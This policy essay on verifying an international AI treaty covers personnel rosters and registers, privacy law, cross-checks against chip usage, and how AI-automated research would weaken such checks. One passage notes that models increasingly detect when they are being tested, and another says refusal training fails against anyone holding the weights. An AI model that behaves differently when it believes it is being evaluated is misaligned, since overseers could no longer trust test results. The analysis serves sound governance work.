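Drafters could reduce intrusion and disclosure by giving the verifier less information. The lightest option is a headcount like the one in the biological weapons forms. A developer might report that 412 people work on a project and 90 of them can change the training code, and the verifier could check both figures against the access logs. But if the total fell from 412 to 405, the verifier could not tell whether seven people had left or 107 had left and 100 had joined. It would also have no names to choose interviewees from. Headcounts are somewhat useful for a declared project, but a headcount of a country's experts would reveal almost nothing about what they are doing.

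Coded identities preserve much more. The state gives each covered person a random number and keeps the key. The verifier might see that person 4417 left a declared project in June and started at a university the following April. The state would have to reveal who she is only if the verifier asked to interview her.

The verifier would need protection against a state sending a well-coached substitute. The state could deposit a digital fingerprint of each name and number in advance, using the escrow method described earlier, and the verifier could check the interviewee's identity against it. Each fingerprint would have to include a long secret random number. Otherwise, an adversary could compute the fingerprints of every known AI researcher and look for matches.

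Replacing names with codes makes missing people harder to notice. If Iraq's list had used codes, Hans Blix would have known that it was too short but not who was missing. Matching software that could check a roster could also compare the hidden names with published author lists, though this would not reveal missing people who have never published.

The codes may not hide people's identities either. If only one person left a certain laboratory in the second week of June and joined a certain start-up the next spring, anyone with access to professional networking sites could work out who she was. The state could make the record less specific by giving only the quarter in which she moved and the type of employer, but the verifier would then be unable to see patterns such as several specialists joining the same little-known company.

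Another option is for the state or developer to keep full records but disclose them only on request. Scher thinks such recordkeeping would be easier to introduce than permanent auditors, and probably more acceptable, but would provide weaker evidence. Random requests could still catch a good deal of false reporting. If a roster has 500 entries, ten of them false, and the verifier examines 50 at random each year, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one false entry, while 90% of the entries stay private. The verifier would still have to recognise the entry as false, and sampling would never find people whom the developer left off the roster.

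Requests can also reveal what the verifier suspects. If the verifier asks for the records of three people who all worked on the same cluster, the state can guess why and prepare those people for questions. The verifier could hide its interest by asking for 30 unrelated records at the same time, but that would intrude on 30 more people.

A treaty could also delay disclosure. Harack and colleagues propose that states start by opening old deposits and gradually shorten the delay as they gain confidence. A two-year-old list of who worked where would be less useful for recruiting or attacking people, but also less useful to the verifier, because a covert training run could be over before its staff appeared on any list.

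Named entries seem reasonable for most people at private developers, since their names add little to what is already public. Codes would be more useful for people in military and intelligence bodies, provided the verifier could still choose some of them for interviews. Reporting only headcounts would lose most of the value of either model.

### Privacy law and political misuse

A treaty would have to fit with data protection laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to have a legal basis for holding personal data, to collect no more than it needs for a stated purpose, and to delete the data when that purpose ends. A treaty could provide the legal basis, and governments can claim exemptions for national security, but an open-ended register would still be harder to justify than a roster. A roster entry is needed only until the project or the post-departure period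 ends. With a register, the state would have to explain why it still needed an entry for someone who had left AI work and taught mathematics for ten years.

Sending the data abroad raises further problems. In 2020, the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for transferring personal data to American companies because of US surveillance powers, and the EU adopted a replacement in 2023. Chinese law forbids organisations to give personal data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would send a register to teams linked to American and Chinese intelligence, and European researchers would probably challenge such a transfer. Replacing names with codes might help, but data that somebody can link back to a person still counts as personal data under European law.

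People who join a declared project after a treaty takes effect can at least learn about its duties before they accept the job. Many people on a register would not have had that chance, because the treaty would cover them for work they did before it existed.

Governments could also abuse the system. Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use verification measures to repress political opponents, conduct excessive surveillance or suppress legitimate research. He considers this risk low for whistleblower programmes, but thinks some other measures would need extremely careful implementation. A register is probably among the riskier measures, since a government could list a critic as an expert. A roster would be harder to abuse this way, because the developer would have to claim that the critic worked on a project she had never joined.

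Some of Scher's proposals for reviewing code could limit abuse of a personnel register. He suggests that automated systems examine sensitive material and report only findings relevant to compliance, with a human looking further when necessary. On a register, software might flag a group of specialists who had all moved to an unknown employer and keep everyone else's entries sealed. Scher also points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people. If AI systems take over more of the research, a treaty could rely more on their logs and require less reporting from engineers.

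Secrecy would make abuse difficult to detect. ICO's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2011), a decision by Britain's information regulator, allowed the ministry to withhold, on national security grounds, a breakdown of refused applications under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. A tribunal dismissed the appeal. Without such figures, outsiders can't easily check whether a scheme treats some groups unfairly. Governments would probably guard a treaty register even more closely.

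A covered person would therefore need a way to contest her entry on the register. The Select Agent Program lets people appeal if it denies, limits or revokes their access, and the CDC expects about 22 appeals a year, including those from institutions. If a government registered someone for political reasons, appealing to that government would be little use. For international search warrants, Scher suggests a judge appointed by an international body with the host country's consent, to guard against both lenient governments and overreaching foreign ones. The same judge could hear appeals from people on the register and order the state to remove anyone who did not meet the entry condition.

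## Can the two models be combined, and would a combination last?

A treaty can use both a roster and a register. Rosters are cheaper to keep and harder to abuse, so drafters could start with them and add only as much person-based coverage as they need to fix a particular weakness.

The three designs below combine project-based and person-based coverage in different ways. They are illustrations built from elements of published proposals and existing laws, and nobody appears to have proposed any of them as a whole. The closest published idea comes from Scher, who expects both high-risk organisations and high-risk individuals to declare themselves.

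### Three combined designs

| Part of the rule | Continuing roster | Roster with a core register | Roster with inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Starting work on a declared training project | Roster: starting work on a declared project. Register: having led a major part of a frontier model's development | Roster: starting work on a declared project. Inquiry: evidence that links a person to a possible violation |
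| Exit condition | Spending three years outside AI development | Roster: leaving the project. Register: a review every three years finds the person's knowledge out of date | Roster: leaving the project. Inquiry: the verifier closes it, or six months pass without new evidence |
| Who reports | The developer until the person leaves, then the person and each new employer | The developer keeps the roster, and the state keeps the register | The developer keeps the roster, and the state answers questions about the person |
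| Duties | Interviews about the project, then notice of job changes and an occasional interview | Interviews about the project. Registered people also give interviews and notice of job changes in any job | Interviews about the project. In an inquiry, the person's employment records and an interview about current work |

A continuing roster lets the verifier keep track of people between projects. The extra list would stay fairly short. Under the earlier turnover assumptions, 300 people a year would leave a declared project for somewhere that has none. About 900 would be in the post-departure period at any time, or somewhat more if some restart that period by taking another AI job.

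This design leaves out anyone who was never on a roster. A state could staff a covert project from a university department or an intelligence agency without having to report any of those people. Researchers who had worked only on models below the compute threshold would also not be covered.

A core register would include only those of these people whose experience would be most valuable to a covert project. Suppose it has 300 names, and an interview with a covert worker again has a 10% chance of exposing the project. If three of the 300 worked on the project, 250 random interviews a year would give a 23% chance of detection. A register of 5,000 would need to include 50 of the project's staff to give about the same chance with the same number of interviews. At 15% turnover, the small register would add about 345 reports a year, compared with 5,750 for the large one.

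The main weakness of a core register is that the state knows whom to avoid. If the project uses none of the 300, the chance of detection through these interviews falls to zero, although the state then has to do without its most experienced people. A short list of a country's best AI developers would also be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than a long one, because the service would not have to pick out the important names itself.

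A roster with inquiries intrudes on the fewest people, because nobody outside a declared project has any duties until the verifier has evidence that points to them, such as payments linked to secret chip rentals. The Additional Protocol similarly lets nuclear inspectors visit some locations to follow up an inconsistency. Scher suggests another possible trigger, an AI model whose abilities have improved for no apparent reason. Scher treats such a result only as a reason to investigate further, because researchers can't yet predict well what a given amount of training will produce, and models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

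The drawback is that the verifier may start an inquiry with no record of where people used to work. Hans Blix could tell that Iraq's list was too short only because an earlier inspectorate had collected names. States may also hesitate to begin an inquiry. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this power. A treaty could make inquiries seem less like accusations by requiring a few in every country each year, some chosen at random.

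If a treaty halted frontier training, the core register would be the most useful of the three designs. Frontier projects would close and their rosters would empty, and the continuing roster would lose most of its names after three years. An inquiry would have only old staff lists to start from. People on the core register would stay covered until a review found their knowledge out of date, which could take more than a decade under a halt.

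### Cross-checking people against chips

Each design is more useful when the verifier compares its lists with other records. A mismatch gives inspectors a specific question to ask, though it doesn't prove a violation.

Suppose a register shows that a specialist in reinforcement learning left her company in March and has had no known employer since. She may be ill, be writing a book, or have joined a lawful military programme or a covert project. The verifier can ask her home state where she works and check the answer against records that the state would find hard to fake.

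A false job is harder to spot because the register still shows an employer. Scher points out that companies already use network activity and badge records to find employees who secretly hold a second job. Inspectors could use the same kinds of records to check whether a person does the job listed in the register.

Inspectors can also use information about chips to check the rosters. For example, a data centre with 32,000 H100s might run near full power for three months, enough for a training run of about 10²⁶ operations, while no roster lists anybody who starts jobs there. The operator may be using the chips to answer customers' queries, in which case it can show the logs. If it can't, inspectors will want to know who is using the data centre. Conversely, if a roster lists 200 people but their declared chips could support only small experiments, they may be using other chips elsewhere.

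Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of hardware check whose results could be compared with staff records: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. A determined state could probably get around all three until researchers develop them further, so the verifier might have to rely on simpler evidence in a treaty's early years. According to MIRI, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres almost immediately, if states let them in.

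A state could try to hide a real mismatch among hundreds of trivial ones, for example by moving people between projects every week. Harack and colleagues foresee this problem with declarations in general, and suggest that a treaty limit how many a state may submit and how complicated they may be. They also cite the START nuclear treaty, which required each side to broadcast data from its missile tests in a form the other could read. An AI treaty could similarly ban practices that make staff hard to trace, such as shared accounts on a training cluster.

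Comparing records also makes them more revealing. Harack and colleagues warn that a combination of checks may harm a state's security more than any one of them alone. A chip log might show only that a cluster was busy, and a register might show only that an engineer had changed jobs. Together, they could show a rival who runs which secret programme.

### Two lists from the same source

A second check is most valuable when it doesn't fail in the same cases as the first. In the earlier example from Harack and colleagues, evasion chances of 20% and 5% multiply to 1% only if the two checks are independent. If the 20% applies to a roster and the 5% to a register, the general rule is:

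P(evading both) = P(evading the roster) × P(evading the register, given that the violator has evaded the roster)

If evading the roster makes no difference to the chance of evading the register, a violator's chance of evading both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. If everyone who evades the register also evades the roster, a quarter of the violators who evade the roster also evade the register. The chance of evading both is then 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, the same as with the register alone.

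A roster and a register will omit the same people if both come from the same incomplete employer records. Suppose 500 people work on a company's models, but the company employs 20 of them through a catering contractor, and its personnel database lists only the other 480. If the company compiles its roster from that database and the state uses it to compile the register, the two lists will match, but both will leave out the 20 contract workers. The match therefore gives the verifier no evidence that either list is complete.

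If the state compiled the register from published papers, conference programmes and previous employers' records, the register might include 60% of the people in the field. About 12 of the missing 20 would probably be on it, and the verifier could ask why these known AI specialists work for a caterer.

This complicates the earlier suggestion that states build a register from old rosters. Old rosters provide a separate check on people who have changed employers. If an engineer worked openly for one company in 2028 and secretly for another in 2031, the second company can't remove her from the first one's records. But old rosters add little for someone who has only ever worked for the company under suspicion.

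If a government is behind the violation, it may control every list that its companies and agencies submit. The verifier then needs at least one source that the government doesn't control, such as foreign co-authors, chip makers' sales records or the verifier's own intelligence.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent". That seems more accurate for a chip check and a personnel check than for two personnel checks. Interviews and whistleblower programmes can both fail if everyone involved is loyal, so a state that picks its staff carefully may defeat both at once, though it would still have to get past hardware checks such as power meters.

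### How much of the research AI already does

All three designs assume that frontier research needs people. Scher argues that this may stop being true. Most AI research currently takes both human experts and computing power, but once AI systems are good enough at it, "only compute is needed". AI systems are also easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially if small enough to run on consumer hardware. Evidence from late 2026 shows AI speeding up research for at least one leading developer, although people are still needed.

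The most detailed evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had access to the company's internal data for 11 weeks, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Although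 Anthropic had invited METR in, it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. A treaty verifier should expect at least as much reluctance to share evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% figure is too high. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments too, and some of the acceleration will come from those extra chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to:

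L⁰·⁵⁵ × C⁰·⁴⁵

Here L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power used for research. When Tadepalli accounts for growth in C, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

Under the formula, a covert project with only a tenth of an open project's research computing would need about 6.6 times as much labour to keep the same pace. It could recruit more people, each of whom might reveal the project, or run more copies of an AI model, which would also need chips.

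Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credits AI with some of his lab's progress. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (29 November 2026). Here the term means AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems, so scientists are still involved.

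OpenAI also describes humans as "still central". Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with human experts more directly. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and tested how well people and models could design experiments and interpret the results. In each of eight AI research tasks, the person or model described experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours.

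Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the best expert took 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score, Opus 5.5 would take just under nine. Its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of leading models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of computing power used, had doubled only every 14.6 months. The tasks gave quick feedback, and Jaffe and Sherburn set the research problem in advance, so the results don't show whether a model can choose a promising line of research, one of the skills experienced researchers are most valued for.

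### Why a register would weaken before compute rules

A register works partly by pushing a covert project towards less experienced people. If a model can design their experiments, the state running the project loses much less by avoiding people on the register. The experiments may also be too small to notice. TasteVal allows 40 hours of H100 time, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than 1% of the level at which monitoring would begin under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

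Covert teams would probably get smaller as well. In the earlier example with 5,000 registered names and 250 interviews a year, the chance of exposing a project would fall from 22% if 50 registered people worked on it to 2.5% if five did. If each person had a 1% chance of blowing the whistle in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would fall from 39% to 5%. The register would not cover the AI systems that replaced the other 45 people.

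Rules based on computing power should last longer, because experiments and AI systems that do research both run on chips. Besides the workload logs and reruns described earlier, MIRI suggests using power draw to distinguish training from other work. None of these checks depends on whether a person or an AI agent started the job.

Heavy use of AI researchers could even make a project easier to find. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. At the earlier price of $3 an hour for an H100, that would rent about 320 chips around the clock. The agents may actually use fewer chips if that spending is at retail prices.

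Compute rules would still weaken. At the threefold yearly rate used earlier, the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold in just over two years. If AI doubled that pace, so that the computation needed fell ninefold each year, a tenfold drop would take just over one year. Thresholds would need cutting twice as often, and smaller hidden sites would become dangerous sooner. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, since a covert project could use them to run both experiments and unmonitored AI researchers.

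Under project-based coverage, automation would not remove developers' duty to declare large training runs, because that duty depends on computation. But their rosters would contain fewer people, and comparing the number of people with the number of chips would become less informative. A cluster of 32,000 H100s with five people on its roster looks suspicious today, but it might be normal if AI agents did most of the work.

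### The people who direct the AI

Until AI can do all of the research, the people who direct AI agents may matter more to a verifier than individual researchers do now. Somebody has to decide what the agents work on, give them chips and approve large runs. If five people direct work that once took 50, each will probably know much more about the project, so an interview with any one of them is more likely to expose it.

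A verifier could also interview such a small group regularly. Suppose all five covert workers were on a core register of 300 people, and the verifier interviewed everyone on it once a year. If each interview with a covert worker still had a 10% chance of exposing the project, the yearly chance of detection would be 41%. A small register may therefore remain useful for longer than a large one, provided it includes the right people.

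To include them, drafters would have to change the entry condition. Experience of pretraining would matter less than authority over computing power, such as permission to run thousands of agents or approve a large training run. David Luan's estimate of fewer than 150 people, mentioned earlier, covers a similar group. At a declared developer, the verifier could identify these people from access permissions and spending approvals. It would have no such records for a covert project, so it would have to rely on the people in charge having once held a similar role at a declared developer.

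A treaty would also need controls on the AI systems themselves. Scher suggests allowing monitored chips to run only approved models. He also suggests stopping developers from building models that can do AI research, perhaps by limiting code to 5% of the training data. He acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so officials might approve a model that was better at research than it seemed.

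MIRI proposes that developers train models to respect international agreements. A model might then refuse to help with banned research, as a reluctant engineer might. Jaffe and Sherburn found that two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of their eight research tasks. But MIRI warns that such training can't stop a determined attacker who has the model's weights, and a government with its own covert project would probably have them.
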